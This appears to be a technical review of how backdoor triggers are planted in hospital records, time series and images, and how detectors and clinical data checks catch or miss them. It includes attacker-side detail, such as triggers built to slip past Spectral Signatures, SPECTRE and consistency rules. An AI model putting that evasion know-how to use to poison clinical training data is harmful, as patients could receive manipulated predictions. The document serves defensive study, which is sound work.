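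Only the tests on the forest table, which has seven classes, can support Tajalli and colleagues' conclusion that the backdoors are stealthy. The backdoored models stayed below both thresholds on that table, with Beatrix scores from −0.39 to 0.11. The highest Neural Cleanse score there, 1.91, came from a clean model. Neither defence in this form could flag a hospital model that predicts death or survival, because such a model has only two classes.

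The last test used Google's AutoML, a commercial service that prepares data and trains a model automatically. The researchers uploaded poisoned versions of all five tables. The trigger worked on 97–100% of the records, and the service gave no warning. Google's documentation lists outlier detection among the automatic steps but doesn't describe a specific defence against backdoors, so the attack may not have had any defence to evade. The result still shows that customers shouldn't assume their data is clean because the service gives no warning.

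### What "simple" can mean

Joe and colleagues wrote that a simple method would detect the other triggers in patient records. On these tables, how well a simple method works depends heavily on the trigger. A simple range check with trusted limits catches every out-of-range value. But Isolation Forest, a standard tool that takes a few lines of code, did worse than random flagging against a trigger made of plausible values.

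Neither study tested Mahalanobis distance, the measure that Joe and colleagues proposed. Pleiter and colleagues and Tajalli and colleagues both complain that the field has no agreed way to measure how noticeable a change to a table is. Tajalli and colleagues suggest that such a measure should cover changes in each column and in how the columns relate to one another. Mahalanobis distance covers both for numerical columns, but it handles categories poorly and misses relationships that aren't roughly linear.

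No one has tried a covariance test on the whole table either. The CatBack trigger adds the same amounts to every poisoned record, apart from rounding and cut-offs at the edges of each column's range, so in principle it should add a direction of variation like the one calculated for patient records. It is not known whether that direction would be visible in a table full of categories.

### Tables read at the moment of prediction

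Research on poisoned tables in 2026 has turned to a new kind of model, the tabular foundation model. It uses a set of labelled example rows for each prediction instead of training on a hospital's own records, so an attacker can plant a backdoor in the example rows without waiting for anyone to retrain the model.

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor trigger in tables of network traffic. With 10 poisoned rows among 2,000 examples, the trigger worked on 96% of malicious records in one model and 99.7% in another. They deliberately used a crude trigger, which set the chosen columns to 10 standard deviations above their mean. A range check would probably catch this, although normal network traffic also contains some extreme values. They ran no detector and left checks on the example rows to future work.

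A very simple check can succeed against a related attack. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) considers an attacker who tries to cause a wrong prediction for one particular record by placing exact copies of it, with the wrong label, among the examples. This isn't a backdoor, because it has no reusable trigger. Across 30 tables, a single copy reversed 53% of one model's correct predictions and 65% of another's, and three copies reversed nearly all of them.

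Before making the prediction, the defender can find the copies by searching the examples for duplicates of the record. Without an attack, only 17 of the 1,480 records that Alparslan studied had an exact duplicate among the examples, so the search would seldom raise a false alarm on those tables. It would be much less useful on one of the traffic tables that Nassiri and colleagues used, because 41% of the original rows were duplicates. The defender therefore needs to count the duplicates in clean data first, as with repeated patterns of missing values.

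### Backdoors in time series

Unlike these tables, time series have a time axis. Most recent tests on time series concern forecasting. The attacker plants a trigger and a false continuation in a series, and the model learns to predict that continuation whenever the trigger appears. The data come from traffic sensors, weather stations and electricity meters.

Outlier detectors have done poorly here too. *BACKTIME* (2024) describes an attack that altered 30% of the channels, such as individual traffic sensors, at 3% of the time steps. Two neural-network detectors were trained on clean data and then ranked the time steps of the poisoned series. One scored 50–54% and the other 53–65%, where guessing scores 50%. In *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), whose attack leaves a delay between the trigger and the false continuation, the weaker of these two detectors again did no better than guessing.

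The BackTime attack also rewards triggers that fluctuate, because real traffic data contain a lot of fast noise. Joe and colleagues preferred a smooth trigger for patient records. Either shape can stand out, depending on how quickly clean values change, so a defender has to know that rate for the data at hand.

*TimeGuard* adapts 13 existing defences to forecasting. Spectral Signatures brought almost no benefit. Three detectors that inspect inputs at test time scored between 30% and 61% on the same scale, and those with the lowest scores tended to rank triggered inputs as more normal than clean ones. The paper attributes these results to dilution. When the attacker alters only some channels, a score for the whole input mostly reflects the unaltered ones. The calculation for patient records showed the same effect, since a test on all 17 variables found a trigger in heart rate less often than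 a test on heart rate alone.

A single poisoned stretch of data looks ordinary, but the attacker has to repeat it for the model to learn it. SafeTime, the defence in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, uses a group test to detect this repetition. It looks for movements that recur in a channel, or appear in several channels together, more often than expected from the same hours on other days. It found 2,759 of 2,765 attacked channels in tests that included the BackTime attack. Ignoring outlying values in each channel during training did not reduce BackTime's success.

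SafeTime is meant to find the false continuation, which has no counterpart in a patient record labelled "died" or "survived". In a control experiment more relevant to hospitals, the researchers removed the false continuation and left only the trigger, repeated at the same moments in all 107 attacked traffic sensors. SafeTime still flagged every sensor, so the repeated trigger was enough for detection.

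The paper also tests attackers who know the method and can run it before releasing the data. In the main series of these tests, SafeTime found 351 of 352 attacked channels. Attackers who varied the timing from channel to channel hid up to about half of the channels, but their backdoor then hardly worked. One attacker succeeded by restoring the 95 electricity channels that SafeTime had flagged and leaving the attack only in the one it had missed. That backdoor survived the defence almost intact, but the attacker lost control over all the other channels.

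False alarms could be a problem for a hospital. SafeTime flagged only 16 of the 1,177 channels in the five clean datasets, but 8 of them were among the 21 weather channels. An intensive-care record, with 17 variables, is closer in size to the weather data than to the traffic and electricity data, which have 170 to 358 channels. SafeTime also depends on a daily rhythm and on many similar channels that can substitute for one another. A patient's glucose, height and coma score show little daily rhythm and have little similarity to one another.

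## Detector tests on images and learned features

Researchers have tested backdoor detectors on photographs far more often than on tables or time series. Photographs aren't much like patient records, but a hospital must also choose whether to run a detector on the raw data or on the features a model has learned from it. These features are the internal numbers a neural network computes from each input before making a prediction. A simple detector that fails on a photograph's pixels can work very well on the features, but mainly when the model learned them from data that included the poisoned examples.

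### Spectral Signatures step by step

Tran and colleagues published the Spectral Signatures procedure in 2018:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Collect the network's features for every example with a given label.
3. Subtract the average of those features from each example's features.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
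6. Delete the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

The margin in step 6 means that the defender also deletes clean data. CIFAR-10 has ten labels with 5,000 training images each. A defender who expects 250 poisoned images deletes 375 per label, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of those are clean. The accuracy of the retrained networks hardly changed, but a hospital has fewer death records to train on. If an attacker had relabelled 895 survivors as deaths, the procedure would delete about 1,342 stays from the "died" class. Even if every poisoned stay scored higher than every clean one, the procedure would delete about 447 of the 2,420 genuine deaths (18%). A hospital would do better to inspect the highest-scoring records than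 to delete them automatically.

### Pixels and features

Tran and colleagues used a single coloured pixel, or a small X or L, as the trigger. They first tried the method directly on the images. With 500 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones in a class, the clean images varied too much for the method to separate the two groups.

The learned features gave a much clearer result. The largest singular value measures a class's total spread along its widest direction. Adding backdoored planes to the bird class raised it from 1,194 to 1,613, and adding backdoored cars to the cat class raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. After adjusting for the extra images, the variance in the widest direction grew about 1.7-fold for birds and 3.1-fold for cats. The second-largest singular value rose much less, from 1,116 to 1,207 for birds and from 892 to 1,031 for cats. In both examples, the poisoned group was closer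 to the clean one than the separability lemma requires, so the method can work even when the lemma doesn't guarantee it.

In their main results, Tran and colleagues report 16 attacks, each with 250 or 500 poisoned images. One round of deletion removed every poisoned image in nine of the attacks, and in the worst case it left 57 of 250. After retraining, the trigger's success rate was at most about one percentage point higher than on a network trained without poisoned data.

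These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work for a defender, because the researchers reported the layer of the network where it removed the most poisoned images on average. A defender can't choose a layer that way, although the method also worked on many of the other late layers.

The researchers also merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", to see whether a more varied class would hide the poisoned images. The method still removed every poisoned image in all eight attacks that used "pets" as the target label. This is mildly encouraging for a class such as "died", which mixes many diseases, though a class with only two kinds of animal is an easier test.

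### Why training amplifies a trigger

A poisoned picture of a plane still looks like a plane, but its label is "bird". To fit that label, the network has to give one odd pixel more weight than the rest of the picture. It therefore learns to turn a tiny change in the input into a large change in its features.

A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at 1,024 pixels. If overall brightness typically varies by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, all 3,072 numbers move together, and the spread in that direction is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. Changing one pixel moves a picture by at most √3, or about 1.7, which is less than a third of that spread. In the learned features, by contrast, the average backdoored plane was about 68 units from the average bird, roughly four times the birds' spread of about 17 in their widest direction. Some of that gap comes from the ordinary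 difference between planes and birds.

This also explains why the method works worse on a backdoor that the model has only partly learned. The attack that left 57 poisoned images succeeded only 74% of the time before the deletion. In the main results, every attack with a success rate above 95% left none. An attacker who accepts a lower success rate may therefore have more poisoned images survive the deletion.

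### Strengthening the signal by whitening

Spectral Signatures performed much worse when Hayase and colleagues tested it on other CIFAR-10 attacks. The next table shows the attack success rate for a one-pixel trigger before and after each defence. SPECTRE is their own method. Activation clustering, included for comparison, divides each class into two groups.

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral Signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
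|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 82% | 0% |
| 250 | 89% | 88% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 83% | 84% | 0% |

With 125 poisoned images, Spectral Signatures made the attack stronger. It used a direction unrelated to the backdoor and deleted clean images, which can happen without whitening, as described earlier.

SPECTRE reduces the 4,096 features to at most about 100 directions and whitens them with the robust covariance estimate described earlier. It then scores each image by

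$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{h^TQh}{\mathrm{tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q=\exp\left(\frac{\alpha(\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\Sigma\rVert-1}\right)$$

In this formula, h is the image's whitened features, Σ is the covariance of the whitened features for clean and poisoned images together, and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. If α is 0, every direction counts equally and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of directions. If α is very large, only the direction with the largest variance counts, as in Spectral Signatures. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, which gives high-variance directions more weight but still counts the rest. In one test with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the highest-variance direction alone missed 118 of them, scoring by total distance missed 3, and scoring with α set to 4 missed none.

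The robust estimate matters as much as the score. In the earlier example with 250 poisoned images, whitening with the ordinary covariance, or not whitening at all, left most of them in the data.

Detection also depends on the number of directions kept. Fixing the number at 20 or 100 for every test worked well on average but missed nearly all the poisoned images in the worst case. SPECTRE tries many values, whitens with the images that remain after each trial deletion, and keeps the value that gives the highest average score. This removed 98% of the poisoned images on average and 87% in the worst case. The same average score identified the target label in every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time.

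One of the attacks adds a faint wave across the whole picture, so it resembles a temporal-covariance trigger more than a single pixel does. With 500 poisoned images, it succeeded 97.5% of the time. Spectral Signatures had no effect on it, while SPECTRE cut the success rate to 0.4%. A trigger can therefore have a high success rate without dominating the features, and a defender who expects a trigger spread thinly over many cells should use whitening.

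*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on small synthetic training sets that stand in for much larger ones. SPECTRE sometimes worked on pictures of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another photograph collection, even though the defender knew the target class.

### Looking for fast fluctuations

A defender can also make a trigger easier to detect without a trained copy of the suspect model. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) rewrote each image as a sum of waves, from slow changes across the whole picture to fast changes between neighbouring pixels. Colours in a natural photograph mostly change gradually, so the fast waves are weak, but all eight triggers they examined added strong ones. For example, a small patch has sharp edges, and blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels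 less alike.

Researchers trained a detector on clean images and on copies they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends. The training data included none of the attackers' triggers, but the detector caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. A similar detector that used the pixels directly caught between 0% and 72% on CIFAR-10, depending on the trigger.

Half of the test images carried triggers, so the published accuracies imply false-positive rates of about 2% on CIFAR-10, 1% on a set of faces and 12% on traffic signs. At 12%, a defender would have to review many clean images.

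The detector also needs clean data from the setting where it will be used. When Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 detector to traffic signs, it still caught nearly every trigger but wrongly flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Retuning it with 100 clean signs and 100 altered ones reduced that share to about 17%, but also lowered the detection rate for one kind of trigger, a faint blended picture, from 96% to 46%.

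White noise in a slow clinical series stands out for the same reason. In the heart-rate example, where neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.95, the fastest half of the waves holds only about 1.6% of the clean variance. White noise spreads its variance evenly, so half of it falls in these fast waves. If the noise typically changes each reading by 5.3 beats, it raises their variance about 3.5-fold. A temporal-covariance trigger with the same typical change per reading raises it by 8%.

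The calculation assumes hourly measurements. When software fills gaps by carrying old readings forward, the record jumps at the next new reading. These jumps contain high frequencies, as the edge of a patch does, so this detector would also need retuning for a ward that measures less often.

Zeng and colleagues then built a smooth trigger without high-frequency components, as Joe and colleagues did for patient records in the same year. Zeng and colleagues' trigger worked 97.25% of the time at a 10% poisoning rate. Smoothing an ordinary patch or picture gave triggers that worked only about 76% of the time, so smooth triggers were less effective unless the attacker designed them carefully.

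Smooth triggers were also detectable. After further training on examples of the new trigger, the detector classified images as clean or triggered with 82% accuracy, and it detected 89% of other smoothed triggers it hadn't seen. Training it on simpler smoothed patterns didn't help it detect new ones. A hospital could likewise train a detector on its own simulated temporal-covariance triggers, though the earlier calculations suggest a single record contains much less evidence than an image.

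### Poisoned images that look clean even in the features

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, tested Spectral Signatures against a clean-label attack. The poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class, and the attacker reveals the trigger only at test time, so it never appears in the training data.

The detector was tested on ten pairs of ImageNet classes. Each target class had 800 clean and 100 poisoned images, and the detector removed the 135 with the highest scores. It found none of the poisoned images in eight pairs, 8 in another and 55 in the last. Removing 135 images at random would find about 15, so the detector did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs, even though it was given the class to search.

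The network's training helps to explain this. Saha and colleagues took a network already trained on clean images, froze its features and trained only the last layer. The poisoned images therefore couldn't change the features, and nothing amplified the trigger. When they retrained three layers instead of one, the attack became weaker, and the network classified 65% of triggered images correctly, up from 50%. They don't report how the detector performed in that case.

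Attackers can also defeat these detectors without freezing the features. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained whole networks on CIFAR-10, with only 150 mislabelled poisoned images in most attacks. They compared six standard attacks with two of their own, designed to keep poisoned and clean features from separating.

| | Poisoned images removed, standard attacks | Poisoned images removed, new attacks | Clean images removed |
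|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 54–98% | 10–13% | 4–5% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0–7% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 0–7% | 0.2–0.5% |

SPECTRE worked almost perfectly against the standard attacks but barely worked against the new ones, which still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time after it had cleaned the data. This supports the warning from Khaddaj and colleagues that an attacker can target the assumptions a defence relies on.

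On a dataset with no poisoned images, Spectral Signatures deleted 15% of the data and SPECTRE deleted 1.5%. Both methods delete their highest-scoring examples whether or not any are poisoned, so these figures are not false alarm rates in the usual sense. To find out whether an attack has happened, a defender needs to compare the scores with those from trusted data.

### Dividing each class in two

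Activation clustering uses the same features as Spectral Signatures but looks for a separate group instead of a direction in which the features vary widely. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) is based on the idea that a network labels a genuine bird image and a backdoored plane image "bird" for different reasons. The defender collects the features from the last hidden layer for one label, reduces them to a few dimensions and divides them into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each example to the nearer of two centres. The researchers also tried DBSCAN and two other clustering methods, but k-means best combined speed and accuracy. They applied the method to film reviews as well as images.

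*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that k-means always returns two clusters, even if every example is clean. The defender therefore needs a rule for deciding when a cluster is suspicious, such as flagging any that is unusually small. The survey adds that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, may not form a separate cluster.

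This may be why the method's results in the last table range from 0% to 100%. In three of the six standard attacks, it removed about a third of the poisoned images on average over three runs, probably because it found nearly all of them in one run and none in the other two. A hospital that trains a detection model once could get either outcome, so it should repeat the test with several random starting points.

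### A test on chest X-rays

Tamang (2026) ran the most relevant recent test on medical data in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*. He trained small networks on 4,708 low-resolution chest X-rays, labelled as pneumonia or normal, and on CIFAR-10. He poisoned some images by adding a bright square near the corner and giving them the target label, which was "normal" for the X-rays. He ran each setting five times at poisoning rates of 0%, 1%, 5% and 10%.

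On the X-rays, activation clustering caught more than 99% of the poisoned images at every rate. Tamang flagged the smaller cluster in a class only if it contained at most 35% of that class, and this rule produced no false alarms on the clean X-rays. But on clean CIFAR-10 images, it flagged 3.5% and 3.0% of the data in two of the five runs and nothing in the other three.

Spectral Signatures scores lower as the poisoning rate rises, mostly because of how Tamang calculates the score. He ranks images within each class, then pools the classes and measures how often a poisoned image ranks above a clean one. If poisoned images fill the top 28% of one class, some of them will still rank below the most unusual clean images in the other class, so even a perfect ranking within each class can't score 100%. The next table compares his results with the highest possible scores, calculated from the class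 sizes.

| | Poisoned share of the target class | Highest possible score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% poisoned | 4% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| X-rays, 5% poisoned | 16% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| X-rays, 10% poisoned | 28% | 90.0% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% poisoned | 9% | 95.9% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% poisoned | 33% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% poisoned | 50% | 77.8% | 54.5% |

The method ranked the X-rays almost perfectly within the target class at all three rates. It failed outright only in the last row, where guessing would score 50%. Activation clustering also detected nothing there, although the trigger worked 97% of the time.

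Both failures probably happened because the attack had doubled the target class, leaving half of it poisoned. Such a class may have no cluster small enough to pass the 35% rule. Tamang gives this explanation for activation clustering but does not explain why Spectral Signatures failed. It probably failed because the class average now lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups. Both groups are then equally far from the average, and squaring the distance removes the sign that shows which side each image is on. The 2018 definition of separability excludes this case by requiring a poisoned share below one half. A defender could keep the sign and look for two humps in the unsquared scores.

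Averaging the outputs of the two detectors, the spectral rank and the clustering flag, raised the score on the X-rays to at least 99.6%, but clustering alone was already nearly perfect. In one run at 5%, clustering caught all 235 poisoned X-rays, while a rule that required both detectors to agree caught 145. The rule could catch no more because it flags at most the top tenth of each class, which was 145 images here.

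The trigger was also crude. Every poisoned image had the same square of nine pixels at maximum brightness, so a defender could find it by counting repeated values in that corner. The test shows that these detectors can work on medical images, but not that they would catch a trigger designed to blend in.

### Other tests from 2026

Many hospitals adapt a large medical model instead of training their own. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) study four such models for chest X-rays and tissue images. The user leaves the model unchanged and trains only a short prompt, a set of numbers added to the model's text input. The attacker hides the backdoor in that prompt.

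Khan and colleagues describe activation clustering and similar defences as largely unexplored for these models, and they didn't test activation clustering themselves. They compared four image filters, including blurring and heavy compression, with a method that trains a replacement prompt on a small clean dataset. The replacement prompt weakened the backdoor more consistently than the filters did. Spectral Signatures may not work as well here as on a network trained from scratch, because the image features are frozen and the poisoned examples can't reshape them.

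*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) still uses both Spectral Signatures and activation clustering as a first filter for networks that several institutions train jointly without sharing their data. Each institution flags its own suspicious examples, and a later step uses what the flagged examples have in common to remove the backdoor from the finished model. The full system cut attack success to as little as 3.88% in tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. That figure doesn't measure how many poisoned examples the filter caught, and neither dataset is medical.

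### Trying this on patient records

No one seems to have published a test of these feature-based detectors on hourly patient records. Some of the findings should still apply because they follow from arithmetic. K-means will divide the "died" class in two whether or not it contains poisoned stays. The 35% rule will miss an attack that poisons more than about 7.3% of the benchmark's training stays, because the poisoned stays would then make up over 35% of the "died" class. Recorded mortality would have risen from 13.5% to about 21% by that point, so counting deaths would catch the attacks that the rule misses.

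Whitening should also help with patient records, because differences in patients' overall levels can hide a trigger just as differences in brightness can in images. Tran and colleagues failed on raw pixels, but they didn't whiten them, so their result isn't a good reason to skip raw patient data. Testing whitened hourly readings takes little computation and doesn't depend on how a network trains.

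Learned features are much less certain to amplify the trigger in patient records. A logistic regression has no hidden layer, so it has no learned features to test. A hospital that uses one could train a small neural network on the same records only as a detector, but that network would first have to learn the backdoor. The networks that Joe and colleagues attacked clearly learned it. However, missing cells make the trigger differ from record to record, so the features of poisoned records may not form one tight group. On ordinary tables, Spectral Signatures worked for some triggers and failed for others that resembled the target class.

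Whitening the features is also harder than whitening the readings. With raw data, the defender can use the "survived" stays as a clean reference when the target label is "died". Training makes the features of the two classes differ, so the survivors' covariance may be a poor guide to the features of patients who died. SPECTRE avoids this by estimating the clean covariance within the suspect class, but that class has only a few thousand stays.

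A hospital could settle much of this with its own trusted records. It could add several kinds of simulated triggers to a copy of the data, train a network on that copy, and run the same detectors on the whitened readings and on the network's learned features. Repeating the procedure on an unaltered copy would give the false-positive rate, and several training runs would show how much the results vary by chance.

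## Routine quality checks on hospital data

Hospitals and data teams already check their records for accidental errors such as typing mistakes, blood samples diluted by a drip and mislabelled tubes. A plausibility range sets limits on single values, a delta check compares a new result with the patient's previous one, and a consistency rule compares fields that should agree. Plausibility ranges would miss nearly all the triggers that Joe and colleagues drew in 2021. Delta checks could catch white noise in a slow variable. Consistency rules are the most promising of these checks against the temporal-covariance trigger, but an attacker who knows the rules can design a trigger that follows them.

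### Plausibility ranges

A plausibility range is a range check with limits so wide that hardly any true value falls outside them. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* applied such limits to a Florida health system's records of people with type 2 diabetes. It accepted body mass indexes between 12 and 70 and values between 2.5% and 25% for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. In the records from 2013 to 2020, 99.91% of the body mass indexes and 99.98% of the HbA1c values passed. Dates were less reliable, as about 1.3% of visits were dated before the patient's birth or after their death.

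These checks raise few false alarms because they allow almost any value. A patient who is 170 cm tall and weighs 80 kg has a body mass index of 27.7. A trigger that adds 3 cm and 7 kg raises it to 29.1. The attacker could add 100 kg to this patient's weight and the index would still be below the limit of 70.

Tighter limits would catch more but take a lot of upkeep. *A clustering approach for detecting implausible observation values* notes that each type of observation needs its own limits, which may also differ between institutions, and calls this increasingly impractical. Ordinary cleaning offers some protection against crude triggers. Harutyunyan and colleagues deleted extreme outliers when they built the intensive-care benchmark, so a trigger made of wildly abnormal values might never reach the model.

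### How a delta check works

Laboratories have used delta checks since the 1970s, mainly to find samples labeled with the wrong patient's name. Laboratory software compares each new result with the patient's last one and holds it back if the change is too large.

Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, set change limits for a Barcelona hospital using a year of inpatients' results. The limits for each test were the 5th and 95th percentiles of the percentage change between consecutive results, so together they flag 10% of routine results by design. The limits were −4% and +4% for sodium, and −37% and +68% for glucose.

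If a patient's last glucose result was 140 mg/dL, the next one fails the check only if it is below 88 or above 235. If glucose has a standard deviation of 60 mg/dL, a temporal-covariance trigger of strength 2 typically changes a result by about 17 mg/dL.

Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* advise using delta checks only for tests that doctors order often and that have a low index of individuality. A low index means that a measurement varies much less within one patient than between patients, as height does.

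Existing delta checks offer the benchmark limited protection. Of the 17 variables that Horvath and colleagues list, only glucose and pH are laboratory tests. The laboratory also runs its checks before it releases a result, so they miss any changes an attacker makes to the dataset later. A data team that wants this protection has to run delta checks on the assembled records.

### How often delta checks are right

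Delta checks have long been used in practice, but their record isn't encouraging. Ovens and Naugler (2012), in *How useful are delta checks in the 21st century?*, took about 8,000 pairs of results for each of five blood tests from hospital patients in Calgary. They simulated mix-ups by randomly swapping 1% of the second results between patients, then tried published delta checks on the data. The last column of the table is calculated from their detection and false-positive rates.

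| Delta check | Mix-ups caught | Correct results flagged | Share of flags that are real mix-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, change per day | 83% | 50% | 2% |
| Creatinine, change above 50% | 26% | 2.2% | 11% |
| Bicarbonate, change above 7 mmol/L | 17% | 2.0% | 8% |
| Sodium, change above 7 mmol/L | 20% | 2.6% | 7% |
| Potassium, change above 20% | 19% | 6.4% | 3% |

The paper gives 58% for the "best delta check" at this mix-up rate, but that figure combines the study's highest detection rate with its lowest false-positive rate, which came from different checks. The best single check reached 11%. At a more realistic rate of 1 mix-up in 1,000, about 1% of that check's flags would be correct.

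*Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017) covers 4,505 episodes at 49 laboratories in which at least one delta check raised an alert. About 5% involved a problem with the sample or the test, and only 12 episodes (0.3%) involved a mislabelled sample. In a third of the episodes, the alert reflected a real change in the patient. The laboratories released more than half of the results without changing or commenting on them.

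Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro report much better detection. They applied their limits to 43 reports that staff had identified as wrong, mostly because fluid from a drip had contaminated the sample. Single tests caught between 12% and 64% of the errors, and a combination of five caught them all. But the study excluded errors that staff had missed, so it probably over-represents obvious ones. They also give no false-positive rate for the combination. If each of the five limits flags 10% of correct results independently, together they flag 41%.

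A model that learns from several tests at once detects mislabelled samples better than a separate limit for each test. *Development and characterization of neural network-based multianalyte delta checks* assumed that 0.5% of samples are mislabelled and found that at most 1.9% of the flags from one hospital's existing limits would be correct. A neural network that compared results for eight common blood tests between samples taken less than a day and a half apart raised the share of correct flags to 42% while catching half of the mislabelled samples.

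High scores in this field often come from test data in which mix-ups are far more common than in practice. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* (Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 score above 90% using changes in just three blood-count values, but about half of its sample pairs were simulated mix-ups. If a model catches 90% of the mix-ups in such data and 90% of its flags are right, it wrongly flags 10% of correct pairs. At the real rate of roughly 1 mix-up in 1,000, fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

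A mix-up between patients should also be easier to find than a trigger, because the difference between two patients' readings is typically about five times as large as the change the temporal-covariance trigger makes to a reading.

### Smooth triggers pass, jagged ones may not

Delta checks measure the change between consecutive readings. White noise makes these changes larger, while a smooth trigger barely affects them, so delta checks are well suited to detecting white noise in a variable that normally changes slowly.

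Suppose a data team runs delta checks on hourly readings of heart rate and height, with limits set to flag 1% of clean changes. If the correlations are 0.95 for heart rate and 0.99 for height, as before, and height has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the limits are about 15 beats per minute and 3.6 cm. The next table shows the share of hourly changes that would fail the checks, averaged over many possible triggers. Both triggers typically alter each reading by 0.29 standard deviations.

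| | Heart rate | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Clean records | 1% | 1% |
| Temporal-covariance trigger | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| White noise | 11% | 40% |

These rates are per change, and a complete record has 47 changes, so more than a third of clean records would fail at least once. The team should therefore count failures instead of reacting to each one. As with the distance test, gaps between measurements would make white noise harder to find.

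Laboratories have recently started counting failures too. In *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026) track the share of patients whose creatinine result fails the check, because a sudden rise may mean that the analyser is faulty. A defender could use the same method to test training data as a group. If an attacker added white noise to heart rate in 1% of the benchmark's training stays, the share of failed changes would rise from 1% to 1.1%. The increase is about ten times the typical chance variation across 840,000 changes, assuming they are independent and the defender knows the normal share precisely. A temporal-covariance trigger would add only 0.003 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

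A delta check can still expose a smooth trigger where altered data meet unaltered data. If the trigger adds 3 cm to every height in an intensive-care stay, the heights agree with one another but not with the height from the patient's last admission. But height is an error-prone field. *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments*, a review of methods for checking records, reports more errors in height than in weight, probably because hospital systems have separate fields for estimated, reported and measured height. A 3 cm difference between two admissions may therefore be common in clean data.

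### Rules that link columns

A consistency rule can catch a record in which every value is valid but the combination is wrong. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* gives the example of a cancer registry entry for a woman with prostate cancer. A good rule flags this impossible entry but not the paper's contrasting example of a man with breast cancer, which is improbable but real.

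The benchmark has two sets of columns in which one value can be calculated, at least roughly, from the others. The Glasgow coma scale scores a patient's eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, and the total should equal their sum. Mean blood pressure should be close to one third of the systolic pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic.

Joe and colleagues draw their trigger separately for each variable, so nothing in the design preserves the links between variables. They didn't test this, and no one else seems to have. The figures below are therefore calculations from the published design, with assumed values for how much patients vary.

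Suppose a patient scores 3 for eyes, 4 for speech and 5 for movement on the coma scale, for a total of 12. If the trigger lowers the total to 11 but leaves the parts unchanged, the record is impossible, even though 11 is an ordinary total. Now suppose the total has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the parts have standard deviations of 1, 1.8 and 1.2, and the attacker rounds each altered score to the nearest permitted value. At strength 2, the parts would not add up to the total in about 70% of hours for a patient in the middle of the scale. For a fully alert patient, the figure would be about 43%, because scores already at their maximum can't rise.

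The check needs all four scores from the same hour. A poisoned record with several complete sets would probably break the rule at least once, and the errors would tend to recur at the same hours in other poisoned records.

The blood-pressure rule is less exact. A pressure of 120 over 60 has a calculated mean of 80. If the trigger adds 6 to the systolic reading, subtracts 3 from the diastolic and adds 4 to the mean, the record shows 126 over 57 with a mean of 84, while the formula still gives 80. A trigger of strength 2 typically shifts the gap between the recorded and calculated means by 4.6 mmHg, given the standard deviations of 20 and 10 mmHg and the correlation of 0.8 used earlier.

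A defender is more likely to notice this in one record if clean records follow the formula closely. If the gap has a standard deviation of 4 mmHg in clean records, it exceeds 10 mmHg in about 1% of clean hours and 10% of altered ones. Over 48 hours, the gap would exceed 10 mmHg at least once in nearly half of clean records.

The rule is more useful for testing groups of stays. If 5% of the training stays were poisoned and relabelled as deaths, the trigger would typically shift the average gap among the "died" stays by 1.2 mmHg at any given hour, while chance would shift it by only about 0.1 mmHg. At a 1% poisoning rate, the trigger would still shift it by about 0.3 mmHg. The defender could compare the average with the one for the "survived" stays, but a difference wouldn't prove an attack, since patients who die may have their pressure measured differently.

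A careful attacker can avoid these checks by altering the component values and then recalculating the total score and the mean pressure. The trigger would still have 15 independently drawn variables, with a combined distance of 7.7 instead of 8.2, so the attack should remain almost as strong. The two consistency rules therefore work against the trigger as Joe and colleagues designed it, but this small change would defeat them.

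### How often clean records break the same rules

No one seems to have published a count of how often clean records in this benchmark break either rule, and whether the rules are usable could depend on that number. If a hospital's software calculates the coma total from its parts, clean records will always obey the rule and a single violation deserves attention. If nurses enter the total themselves, some clean records will contain mistakes.

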